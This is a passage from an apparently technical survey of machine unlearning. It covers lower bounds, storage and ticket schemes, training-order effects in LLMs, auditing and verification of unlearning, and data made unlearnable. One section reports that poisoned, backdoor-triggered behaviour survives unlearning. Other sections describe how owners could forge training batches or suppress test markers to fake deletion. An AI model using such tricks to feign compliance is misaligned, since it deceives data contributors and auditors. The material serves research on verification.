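Radić and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound on ε. They consider $N$ datasets that contain the same forget set and produce the same distribution of trained models. After the deletion, each dataset's retraining target falls in its own region with probability at least 1 − κ, and the $N$ regions are at least Δ apart.

An unlearner that always returned the same model would satisfy the definition of unlearning, so they add a condition on usefulness. When the request is empty, the unlearner may move the model by more than a distance $r$ with probability at most Γ(r). For any $r$ below Δ/2, let $u = \kappa + \Gamma(r)$. At Rényi order α, with $\gamma = (\alpha-1)/\alpha$,

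$$\varepsilon \ge \max\Big\{\ln N + \tfrac1\gamma\ln(1-u),\;\; \tfrac1\gamma\ln\tfrac{N-1}{N} - \ln u\Big\}.$$

The two terms are the Rényi versions of the earlier packing and miss-counting bounds. In the example, $N$ is 2 and the targets are 3 apart. If an empty request moves the model a distance of more than 1 only 1% of the time, then at Rényi order 2, ε is at least 3.2. A weaker version of the bound covers datasets whose trained models are nearly identical rather than identical.

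For hard-margin support vector machines, no finite ε is possible. Such a machine finds the smallest weights that give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. Suppose two datasets share a positive example at (0.01, 0), which forces the weights to be (100, 0). The first dataset also has a positive example at (1, 0), and the second has one at (0.02, 0). Neither affects the weights until the shared example is gone, when the targets become (1, 0) and (50, 0). If the unlearner responds to an empty request by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of $d$ weights, then for Δ above $4\sigma\sqrt d$,

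$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{(\Delta/4-\sigma\sqrt d)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma}.$$

Here Δ is 49, so with σ = 1 the bound is about 57 at order 2. Δ grows without limit as the examples near the origin move closer to it, so no fixed ε can hold for all datasets, even for a single deletion. If the machine returned only the direction of its weights, Δ could not exceed 2 and the bound would stay finite.

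Such collisions are common among learners that minimize training errors. Suppose τ labelled examples are enough to identify any rule in a class. Let the forget set contain τ + 1 copies of the examples that identify rule A, and let the retained set contain the examples that identify rule B. Rule A makes at most τ errors across all the data, and every other rule makes at least τ + 1. The learner therefore returns A whatever B is, but after the forget set is deleted it must return B.

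### What the model would have to contain

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much a model must reveal about its training data for forget-only unlearning to be possible. They measure this with mutual information, the average number of bits the model reveals about a randomly drawn dataset.

Suppose a line of 1,024,000 positions is divided into 1,000 equal blocks, with one positive example at a random position in each block. Each block has 1,024 positions, so recording where its example lies takes 10 bits. The leftmost-point learner returns the position of the first example, so its model contains 10 bits of information about the examples' positions. If the first example is deleted, unlearning must return the position of the second. If the first two are deleted, it must return the position of the third, and so on. Each further deletion can require a position about which the original model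 contains no information.

For $n$ examples on $N$ positions, ordinary training thus retains $\log(N/n)$ bits, while exact unlearning of up to $m$ examples requires at least $m\log(N/n)$, provided $m$ is at most $n/2$. For 500 deletions this is 5,000 bits, half of all the information in the dataset. If the unlearner may miss the target with probability β, the requirement falls to

$$m\Big[\log\tfrac Nn - \beta\log\big(\tfrac Nn-1\big) - h(\beta)\Big],$$

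where $h(\beta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability β. At β = 10%, this is still 8.5 bits per deletion. A single cut-off has no room for so much information, so the owner would have to change what the model consists of.

Ridge regression, which fits weights by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, is a more extreme case. Suppose each input is one of several categories and each label is +1 or −1. The fitted weight for a category is then the sum of its labels divided by λ plus its number of examples. If every category has as many positive labels as negative ones, all weights are zero, so the model contains no information about how many examples each category has. But deleting one positive example from a category of $c$ examples should change its weight to $-1/(c-1+\lambda)$. With λ = 1, this is −1/2 for two examples and −1/4 for four. Radić and colleagues prove that for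 some distributions over datasets of $n$ examples, exact forget-only unlearning of a single example requires about $0.2n$ bits, although the ordinary model contains none.

### Storage outside the model

An owner can also store extra information separately. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) studies how much is needed when the learner must return a rule with the fewest possible training errors and the unlearned rule must be identical to the retrained one.

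A different learner for cut-offs needs very little stored information. It starts with the middle position and stops if that cut-off fits all the examples. Otherwise it continues in the half where the fitting cut-offs lie. With a million positions, this takes at most about 20 steps. Deleting examples can only make more cut-offs fit, so a search on the retained data follows the same path and may stop earlier. The owner stores the number of training errors at each step. To unlearn, the owner subtracts the errors on the deleted examples and returns the first cut-off with none left. For the 1,000 examples above, the stored counts take about 220 bits, and the method works for any number of deletions. The 5,000-bit requirement therefore comes from the leftmost-point learner, not from cut-offs in general.

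This choice is unavailable for some classes, such as the class of rules that each label exactly one of $k+1$ positions positive. Ghazi and colleagues prove that any scheme for this class must store a number of bits proportional to $k$. Their proof uses a result from communication complexity. Suppose Alice has a string of $k$ random bits and sends Bob one message from which he can recover any single bit he chooses. The length of that message must be proportional to $k$, even if Bob may be wrong a quarter of the time.

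Alice can use an unlearning scheme to encode this message. For each position from 1 to $k$, she puts one negative example in a training set if the corresponding bit is 0, and two if it is 1. Position $k+1$ gets no examples, so the only rule that fits the training set labels that position positive. She trains on this set and sends Bob the information stored for unlearning.

To read bit $i$, Bob deletes one negative example at position $i$. If the bit is 1, another copy remains, and the unlearner must still answer "$k+1$". If the bit is 0, no example remains, so "$i$" fits equally well. Alice and Bob shuffle the positions beforehand in a way they both know, so the unlearner cannot favour position $k+1$ and answers "$i$" half the time. Repeating the procedure with a second shuffle makes Bob right at least three times in four. The stored information must therefore be about as long as the string.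 For a million positions, unlearning needs on the order of a million stored bits, while the rule takes 20 bits.

The requirement disappears if the learner may also answer that no position is positive. The learner can then give this answer whenever it has no positive examples, and the owner only has to store the positive position and the number of examples at that position.

### The eluder dimension

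*The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on stored information for every class of rules. The unlearner has the easier task of determining whether any rule in the class fits all the retained examples. The bound uses the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of labelled points in which the earlier labels never determine the next one.

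A cut-off on five positions labels every position below it blue and every position from it onwards red. If someone reveals the labels from left to right and all of them are blue, each new label could still have been red. This sequence has length five, so the eluder dimension is 5. The order matters because revealing a blue label at position 5 first would determine all the others. For $N$ positions, the eluder dimension is $N$, whereas the VC dimension is 1.

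Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that on datasets of size $n$, the owner must store at least on the order of $\min(n, e)$ bits for a class with eluder dimension $e$. The bound also holds for approximate unlearning with any fixed δ below ½. In the example with five positions, we can encode a secret string of five bits by putting a red example at every position and adding a blue example at position $i$ whenever bit $i$ is 1. Someone with the stored information can then recover the bits from right to left. For bit $i$, they check whether any cut-off would fit the retained data if the owner deleted every red example except the one at $i$, and every blue example to the right of $i$ (they already know where those are). The remaining red example is compatible with blue examples to its left but not with one at its own position, so some cut-off fits exactly when bit $i$ is 0. The stored information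 reveals all five bits, so it must contain at least five bits.

The binary search needs less storage because it assumes that some cut-off always fits the data. Ghazi and colleagues show that without this assumption, returning the best cut-off also takes storage proportional to the smaller of $n$ and the number of positions.

A class that is easy to learn can therefore require a lot of storage to unlearn. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues construct classes of constant VC dimension for which the owner must store a number of bits proportional to $n$. It remains open whether storage polynomial in the eluder dimension, and in the logarithms of $n$ and the number of possible inputs, is always enough.

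The owner can store less if the number of deletions is limited. If no rule fits the data and at most one example will be deleted, the owner only has to store the examples whose removal would make some rule fit. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, that is at most $d+2$ examples, however large the dataset is. With up to $k$ deletions, the owner stores sets of examples instead, and the number of sets can grow like $(d+2)^k$. This growth is largely unavoidable, because the owner needs at least about $\binom dk$ bits. For 100 features, that is about 4,950 bits for two deletions and 161,700 for three.

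### Tickets

Ghazi and colleagues reduce the owner's storage by giving each contributor a *ticket*, a small piece of information to hand back with a deletion request. Suppose there are eight examples, and the owner can make a short summary of any group and merge two summaries into one. When the owner is learning a cut-off and some cut-off fits the data, the position of a group's rightmost blue example is such a summary.

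The ticket for example 5 contains three summaries, which cover examples 1 to 4, example 6, and examples 7 and 8. If contributor 5 withdraws, merging these gives the summary of the whole retain set. If contributor 1 also withdraws, the summaries of example 2 and of examples 3 and 4 from that person's ticket replace the summary of examples 1 to 4. With a million examples, each ticket has about 20 summaries, and the owner stores only the current model. Total storage still grows with the number of examples, but nobody has to hold much of it.

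Tickets also help with the class that has one positive position, where the difficulty was knowing whether a deletion had removed the last copy of an example. The owner can write the number of copies on each ticket, and if that many tickets for the same example come back, no copies remain. Ghazi and colleagues make these tickets much smaller with a better code, but prove that the sizes of the ticket and the central storage cannot both stay constant as $n$ grows.

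Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that one bit of central storage is enough to test whether any rule fits, if each point also has a ticket whose size depends on the class's *star number*. The star number is the size of the largest set of labelled points that some rule fits and where, for each point, another rule changes that point's label and no others. It is 2 for cut-offs, so their tickets are small, whereas without tickets central storage would have to grow with $n$. But for some classes of constant VC dimension, the tickets must be nearly as large as the dataset.

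Contributors must keep their tickets for years and return them intact. Tickets can also contain information about other people's examples, so the encryption that Ghazi and colleagues propose matters.

### The order of training

A trained model may also lack a record of how it was trained. Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safety data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies *local* unlearning methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set.

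Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Stage A pulls it halfway to 0, and stage B pulls it halfway to 1. Training on A and then B gives 0.5, while training on B and then A gives 0.25. Unlearning B should return the parameter to 0, the result of training on A alone. If each step of gradient ascent increases the distance from 1 by 10%, the B-then-A model reaches the target after three steps, when the A-then-B model is still at 0.33. The A-then-B model comes close after seven steps, but by then the B-then-A model has overshot to −0.46. No single number of steps works for both models, so choosing the right number requires knowing the training order.

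Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression trained in two stages, where each stage penalizes moving away from the previous parameters. If $X$ is the matrix of the $k$ forget inputs and η is the step size, the difference between the two models' parameters after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)^t \Delta_0.$$

The difference between the models grows exponentially in the directions of the forget inputs and stays constant in the rest. Their predictions on new data therefore move apart exponentially, and eventually at most one model can be close to the retraining target. If the forget set is only part of a stage, retraining in each order may give a different target. Even then, the two models cannot both stay close to their targets, because the targets remain a fixed distance apart while the models separate without limit.

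The rate is exponential partly because gradient ascent is unstable and drives even a single model arbitrarily far from its target. After 50 steps, the two models in the example are at −58 and −87. Developers stop much earlier, so Yu and colleagues tested whether training order matters in short runs.

They trained five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three datasets always kept the same order. They then unlearned the refusals in one pass, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants. For gradient ascent, the table shows how far the average log-probability of refusals fell, counting 20 paraphrases. The last column shows how much the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school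 mathematics problems, differed between the best and worst orders.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | GSM8K spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 47 |
| Llama 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 12 |
| Llama 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 57 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 | 28 |

Unlearning worked worst when the refusals came last, in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For Qwen 14B, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely on average in that case. (The two largest models had a lower learning rate during unlearning, so their rows are not comparable with the others.)

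Training order also affected whether the models forgot an answer or only its wording. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two phrasings of the same unsafe answers and unlearned one phrasing. The other phrasing also became unlikely in only two of the six training orders.

Yu and colleagues did not measure how close any of these models came to a retrained one. But all four orders have the same retraining target because the other three stages stayed in the same relative order, so models that behave this differently cannot all match it.

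### Ways around the limits

With access to the retained data, the owner can move the model towards the target or retrain it, which avoids both the limit on forget-only unlearning and the dependence on training order. The storage bounds still apply, because they count retained data as storage. For classes that require a number of bits proportional to $n$, keeping the whole dataset is close to the best an owner can do.

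An owner can also prepare for deletions during training. The method in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) records which examples each training step used and saves the parameters after every step. When someone withdraws an example, the owner restarts training from the first step that used it. With 10,000 steps, 100 examples per step and a million parameters, the saved parameters contain 10 billion numbers. A variant stores only the record of examples and the final model, about 2 million numbers, and retrains fully if training used the deleted example. If the dataset has 10 million examples, training used at most a tenth of them, so most deletions require no retraining. Both versions also need the dataset.

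Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the model whose part contained it, using the rest of that part. This requires storing many models as well as the data.

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) weakens the definition of unlearning instead. They argue that an attacker who breaks into a system can find only what it stores, so unlearning need not imitate retraining on examples the owner has already discarded. Their definition requires every dataset $S$ to have a subset $S'$, chosen before any deletion request. After the deletion, everything in the system must look as if the owner had trained on $S'$ without the forget set. They prove that what remains of $S'$ reveals no more about the deleted examples than the full retain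 set would.

For a support vector machine, $S'$ can consist of the support vectors, the few examples that determine the boundary. If someone withdraws one of them, the owner retrains on the others. Deleting any other example requires no work. Lu and colleagues also give an exact method for linear classification whose storage grows more slowly than the number of examples. They note that this is impossible under the usual definition.

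The weaker definition does not guarantee that the unlearned model is accurate. The leftmost-point learner could satisfy it by storing only the example at 3. If that example were deleted, the learner would have no data left and would return the same default model for both datasets, although one needs a cut-off at 5 and the other at 8. An owner who expects many deletions therefore still has to keep more examples than the current model depends on.

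## Whether unlearning can be verified

People who withdraw their data rarely have access to the model owner's storage or training code. They receive at most the new model, and often only its answers, and must judge from these whether the owner removed their data.

### The same model from different data

A verifier cannot tell from the parameters alone whether a model's owner has carried out unlearning. For example, a learner might return the leftmost positive example. If two people each contributed that example, at 3, and one of them withdraws, retraining returns 3 again, so the owner ends up with the same model whether or not they retrain.

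Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that owners can produce such coincidences on purpose. Most neural networks learn in small steps, each following the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average gradient. For instance, if a model with one parameter moves towards the mean of each batch, the batches {2, 4} and {1, 5} produce the same step. When the contributor of the 4 withdraws, the owner can keep the model and claim that the batch was {1, 5}.

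This trick, called forging, could fool even a verifier who receives a full training log with the batches and intermediate models. The verifier repeats each step and accepts small differences from the log, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues report forging batches for standard models and datasets. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that owners must let outsiders audit how they carried it out.

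The claim that forging invalidates existing approximate unlearning methods is too broad, because it does not hold for certified unlearning. The (ε, δ) definition already describes a procedure, since it compares the probabilities of all the models the procedure might produce. Forging undermines only the practice of presenting a finished model's parameters as proof of unlearning.

Researchers disagree about how well forging works in practice. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a forgery exact if the two gradients are identical and approximate if they differ slightly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing approximate forgeries have errors large enough to detect. These attacks search only among the retained examples, which may not include a good match. An owner willing to invent examples could look for an exact forgery by solving a system of linear equations.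 *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses the replacement data that would reproduce a training step within a given tolerance, but it assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. A verifier with the log, the data and enough computing power could probably detect the known forgeries, but most people who request a deletion have none of these.

### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

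Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define unlearning through a game borrowed from cryptography:

1. The attacker chooses a dataset. The owner trains a model on it and gives the attacker a copy.
2. The attacker chooses a forget set.
3. The owner unlearns it, also retrains from scratch, and presents the two new models in random order.
4. The attacker guesses which one is the unlearned model.

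An unlearning method passes if no efficient attacker, given the unlearned model and one retrained without the deleted examples, can tell which is which noticeably more than half the time. In the white-box version the attacker sees both models' parameters, and in the black-box version it sees only their outputs. A nearest-neighbor classifier passes because deleting examples from its stored list gives exactly the retrained model.

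A deterministic unlearning method always produces the same result from the same model and request, so the attacker can run it on the original model and check whether the output matches the model being tested. If training is random, a retrained model almost never matches, so the attacker can tell unlearning from retraining. If training is deterministic, the attacker can also retrain, and can therefore tell them apart unless the method reproduces retraining exactly.

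This result depends on the attacker having the original model. Suppose a "model" is the sum of some numbers plus random noise, for example 50 + 0.3 = 50.3. To unlearn a 7, the owner subtracts it and gets 43.3. Retraining would give 43 plus fresh noise, perhaps 42.6. Both results have the same probability distribution, so this is exact unlearning with ε = δ = 0. Yet anyone who kept the 50.3 can tell that the 43.3 came from subtracting 7 rather than from retraining. That person also still has a model trained on the withdrawn number, and changing the new model can't fix that. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified unlearning with a tight enough bound may be adequate against attackers who don't have the original.

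The other consequence is that if an owner leaves the model unchanged and uses differential privacy to add fresh noise to every answer, the model must be as useless as an untrained one. Suppose the attacker asks to delete the whole dataset. Retraining then gives an untrained model, and the unlearned model has to be indistinguishable from it. But the unlearned model is the original, so the original must also be indistinguishable from an untrained model.

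The result does not depend on a single request to delete the whole dataset. If each request may cover at most 1% of the original data, a hundred requests can still empty the dataset, and a hundred negligible differences still add up to a negligible difference. The result does require each difference to be negligible. If each request could change the distribution of answers by a total variation distance of 0.01, a hundred could add up to 1, and the original model could be useful. The game itself does not rule out accuracy, since retraining passes it. Brimhall and colleagues limit the result to noise added to answers and exempt differentially private training.

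They also played the game with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They tested three heuristic methods, which have no proven guarantee, and one certified method. The attacker used either a membership inference score, which estimates whether a model trained on given examples, or how much each new model's answers differed from the original's. For random forget sets of every size, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time, and more often for larger sets. When the forget set was an entire class, the attacker was always right.

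The heuristic methods were often detectable because they overcorrected, so the unlearned model showed even weaker signs of training on the forgotten images than a retrained model did. The certified method failed all 128 trials at each of several noise levels. This does not refute its certificate, because an (ε, δ) bound allows some difference between the unlearned and retrained models and does not cover an attacker who has the original model.

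### Measuring ε from outside

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test unlearning methods without giving the auditor the original model. They divide some data into batches, train a model on a random half of them, and then unlearn that half. The auditor has to guess from the unlearned model which batches were in that half.

With six batches there are 20 possible halves. If the method satisfies ε-unlearning with δ = 0, every half leads to nearly the same retrained distribution, to within a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Any two halves then differ by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, so the auditor is right with probability at most

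$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+19}.$$

At ε = 0, an auditor can be right at most 5% of the time, the rate for random guessing. An auditor who was right half the time over very many runs would show that ε is at least $\tfrac12\ln 19$, or about 1.5.

On the image dataset CIFAR-100, the lower bound on ε was 79.5 for gradient ascent on a random forget set and 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set. It was 142.5 for a method that uses the curvature of the loss and is certified only for convex losses, which excludes neural networks. For the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues, the bound was about zero at every setting, even where the theorem guaranteed only an ε of 100,000.

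These figures are not on the same scale. The audits of the heuristic methods used 4,500 batches of one image each, while the audit of the certified method used six batches of 750 because that method leaks so little about single images. With six batches and 100 runs, even perfect guessing would have given a bound of only about 3.2, so the result near zero means that the auditor did no better than chance.

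A low bound may also reflect a weak auditor. Gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, although it did badly on images. The test assumes δ = 0, so even a high bound cannot strictly refute a certificate that allows a positive δ. The auditor must also train and unlearn many times, so the audit tests an algorithm and cannot show that an owner used it for a particular model.

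### Checks that use only a model's answers

Outsiders often want to verify unlearning by questioning a single finished model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested such checks on language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on invented facts, applied unlearning to a subset, and trained reference models without that subset. They ran nine models with five random seeds each, for 45 cases.

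A common check compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never learned the facts, using the phrasings from training. Models that did well on this check still assigned the facts higher probability than the reference did when the phrasing was new. Their average loss was 2.82 nats lower, a factor of about 17 in probability. A check with fixed thresholds was too strict and rejected the reference models themselves in 44 of the 45 cases.

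A better check used new phrasings and compared the forgotten facts with similar facts that no model had learned. It rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. Yang and Yeung then tried models that kept all their knowledge but suppressed the relevant answers. In 12 of 45 cases, such a model passed this check and every further check based on answers alone.

Yang and Yeung describe a finite-query limit on verification but do not state it as a formal theorem. Their argument compares two models that give the same answers to every question on an auditor's list, although one has forgotten the facts and the other retains them. No check based on that list can distinguish the two. Yang and Yeung limit the claim to checks without access to the model's parameters or training process, and they leave open whether random or adaptive questions can do better. Random questions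 do provide some statistical evidence, since if 300 of them reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such questions would. But the model may still reveal a fact in response to a rare question.

There is a separate proven limit on checks that don't use a retrained model. The auditor must still know how well a retrained model would answer, since that model may be able to infer a forgotten fact from the retained data. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the retrained model did far better on forgotten questions than on comparable new ones. The check therefore rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, because none scored as low on the forgotten questions as it required.

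### Altered copies of forgotten examples

A model may also match a retrained one on the forgotten examples but not on slightly altered copies of them. *The Unseen Threat*, from January 2026, presents a theorem about this for inputs on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. It assumes (ε, δ)-unlearning and that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half the sphere. For an input $x$ and a perturbation budget $r$, it states that with probability at least

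$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}\Big(1-O\big(e^{-2\varepsilon-(d-1)r^2/2}\big)\Big),$$

the models disagree at $x$ or somewhere within $r$ of it.

The guarantee is very weak, since its first factor is about 0.00003 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The derivation of that factor is also flawed, because the proof treats an upper bound on the probability of a large gap between the two distributions as a lower bound. The rest of the proof applies the earlier concentration-of-measure argument to disagreements instead of errors, and it requires no certificate.

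Accurate models may agree on far more than half the sphere, but the argument works even if they disagree on only a small part of it. The same argument applies to two models retrained with different random choices, so disagreement alone does not show that a model retains traces of the forgotten data.

*The Unseen Threat* therefore measures *residual knowledge*, the rate at which the unlearned model correctly labels altered copies of a forgotten image, divided by the same rate for a retrained model. A ratio above 1 suggests that some knowledge remains. One test used noisy gradient descent, which is certified under certain assumptions about the loss, to unlearn 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. With random noise of about three grey levels per pixel, 8.5% of these images had a ratio above 1. For another method on a smaller dataset, the share was 11%, rising to 48% at eight grey levels. The paper doesn't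 report how often the ratio between two retrained models exceeds 1, so some of these cases may be due to chance.

The proposed remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to keep its loss low on the retain set and raise it on the forgotten images and their altered copies. On CIFAR-10, the treated model had a test accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 93.3% after retraining, and its residual knowledge stayed near or below 1. But RURK can make the model easier to tell from a retrained one. With noise of eight grey levels, the treated model disagreed with the retrained model on 53% of the altered copies, compared with 26% for the original model before unlearning. The treated model mislabelled 62% of the copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model. An attacker could therefore identify the treated model by its unusually poor performance near the forgotten images, much as in the game of Brimhall and colleagues.

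### Poisoned data

Unlearning could in principle repair a model trained on data that someone has poisoned with harmful examples. These examples can, for instance, teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. *The Unseen Threat* describes experiments in which Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) applied leading unlearning methods to the poisoned examples. The models still reacted to the pattern, unlike models retrained on clean data. An owner who knows the pattern can test whether the model still reacts to it, and if it does, unlearning has failed.

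Contributors could plant a harmless marker in their data and, after requesting deletion, test whether the model still reacts to it. However, Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest model owner can cheat such tests. For example, the owner might remove the model's reaction to the marker but keep everything else it learned from the data.

### What would count as confirmation

An audit can refute a claim of unlearning by finding a fact, a reaction or a statistical trace that a retrained model would not have, but finding none does not confirm the claim, because a better attack or another question might succeed. Confirmation requires a theorem whose assumptions hold for the model, along with evidence that the owner followed the procedure. *zkUnlearner* proposes to supply this evidence with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was carried out correctly without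 revealing the data. Such a proof covers only the computation and data that the owner has declared, so it would still be valid if the owner had kept a copy of the old model, or if a duplicate of a withdrawn photograph remained in the retain set under another name.

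## Data altered so that models cannot learn from it

People can rarely confirm that a model's owner has removed their data, so they may prefer to make the data useless for training before they publish it. Huang, Ma and colleagues did this to photographs in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, which is hard to see. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified about 95% of clean test images correctly. A network trained on the altered images classified only 16% to 20% of them correctly, where random guessing gives 10%.

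### An easy false cue

If someone adds one faint pattern to every picture of a cat and another to every picture of a dog, a network can label its training images by the patterns alone, without learning what a cat looks like. Clean pictures lack these patterns, so the network fails on them.

Huang and colleagues use their own network to compute the changes. They train it for a few steps, adjust the changes to lower its loss on the images, and repeat until it makes almost no errors. An adversarial attack instead changes an image to raise the loss. Training mostly corrects errors, so a network learns little from images whose loss is already close to zero. The method works whether the images of a class share one pattern or each image has its own. Random patterns, one per class, also work, but a trainer can get around them by stopping early, before the network relies on them.

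The changes protect the altered images, but they don't stop anyone from learning the task from other images. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, each image with its own pattern, a network trained on the full set reached 86.9% accuracy. Training on only the clean 20% gave 84.3%, so the altered images contributed little. In a test on faces, they altered the photographs of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others clean. The trained network recognised the 50 people in clean photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it was good at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, even for the 50, because the clean faces were enough to learn which features distinguish people.

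### A guarantee for the trainer

Kumar and colleagues use their certificate for bounded distribution shifts to show that small changes cannot defeat every trainer. The argument has four steps:

1. The owner moves each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most $w$ and keeps its label. The altered distribution is therefore within a Wasserstein distance $w$ of the clean one.
2. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to some of the altered images, trains a network on them, and holds the other altered images back.
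3. The trainer measures the network's accuracy on the held-back images, adding noise to each of them once.
4. By the certificate, the accuracies of this randomized model on clean and altered images differ by at most ψ(w), whatever data the network was trained on. Its clean accuracy is therefore at least the measured accuracy minus ψ(w), apart from sampling error.

With a noise level of σ = 0.4 and $w$ = 0.2, ψ is about 0.20. A measured accuracy of 70% then guarantees at least 50% accuracy on clean images, even though the trainer has never had a clean image. This is because a false cue this small is hard to detect through the noise, so the network cannot rely on it much.

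Applying the certificate twice also limits how low the measured accuracy can be. Suppose some network would be right on 80% of noisy clean images, and $w$ is 0.1, so ψ is about 0.10. That network is right on at least 70% of noisy altered images. The best network for the altered images is therefore also right on at least 70% of them, and on at least 60% of clean ones. These bounds may not hold for real training, which may not find the best network.

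The trainer needs an upper bound on $w$ to calculate the guarantee, but does not need to know the patterns. A bound on the average change is enough. If the owner keeps the size of the changes secret, the model is just as accurate, but the trainer cannot prove it.

The held-back images must also be independent of the training images. The original method breaks this condition because it optimizes all the changes together. Kumar and colleagues therefore computed the changes with a fixed network trained on 20,000 separate images, as a camera with a built-in protection feature might do. Ordinary training on the altered images still produced a classifier that did well on held-back altered images but badly on clean ones. They warn that a dishonest seller could use this to pass off a useless classifier as a good one. When the trainer added noise, the classifier did about equally well on altered and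 clean images, even for large changes, but its overall accuracy fell substantially.

The paper plots the guaranteed accuracies without listing their values, but the formula shows that the guarantee is useful only for small changes. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.4, ψ is 0.97, so even perfect accuracy on altered images would guarantee only 3% on clean ones. Reducing ψ to 0.5 would require a σ of about 1.3, which is more than the difference between black and white.

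### A certificate for the owner

A data owner would like a guaranteed upper limit on the clean accuracy of any model trained on the altered data. No such limit can cover every trainer, because a trainer can ignore the altered data and use other images. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) therefore certifies a limit for a restricted set of networks.

The owner first trains a network on the altered data. This network, the surrogate, has a list of weights $\hat\theta$. The owner then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights, measures the resulting network's accuracy on clean images, and repeats this 1,000 times. The certified limit is the accuracy that a share $\bar q$ of such noisy networks do not exceed, where

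$$\bar q = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

If someone shifts the surrogate's weights by a distance of at most η and then adds the same kind of noise, the resulting network stays within the limit with probability at least $q$. The proof is the same as for randomized smoothing, except that the noise is added to the weights instead of the pixels.

With $q$ = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, $\bar q$ is 99.4%. The limit for the data that Wang and colleagues designed to lower it is 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.6% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Random guessing would give 10%, 1% and 1%.

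These figures are close to chance, but they describe networks whose weights have been changed at random, which nobody would use. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with σ = 0.8 typically moves it about 2,650 in weight space. A specific network much closer to the surrogate can be far more accurate without violating the certificate, because random noise would almost never produce it.

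Wang and colleagues show how accurate networks with nearby weights can be. They trained an ordinary network on their altered CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on 20% of the clean training set. Its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 72.4%, and moving the weights a distance of at most 1 was enough for most of this gain. Huang and colleagues got 84.3% by training on a clean 20% alone, so the fine-tuning is more a test of the certificate than a practical attack. The surrogate was harder to repair, and its accuracy rose only from 10.7% to 13.0%, but Wang and colleagues had trained it specially to tolerate noise on its weights.

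Wang and colleagues argue that the certificate can still cover separate training runs, because the weights of ten networks trained on the altered data differed by a standard deviation of only 0.01. Over 11 million weights, however, this amounts to a distance of about 33, far more than η. The noise could in principle produce any network, but the certificate doesn't bound the accuracy of the particular network from a given training run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may fall outside the certified set, and they test those cases only by experiment.

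The certificates for trainers and owners are compatible because they cover different networks. Kumar and colleagues prove that a trainer who adds noise to the images can keep some clean accuracy under any small enough alteration, provided the network does well on altered images. Wang and colleagues prove that for one altered dataset, at least 90% of the networks drawn at random around a chosen point have low clean accuracy. The trainer's network need not resemble a typical network from that random draw.

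### Adversarial training

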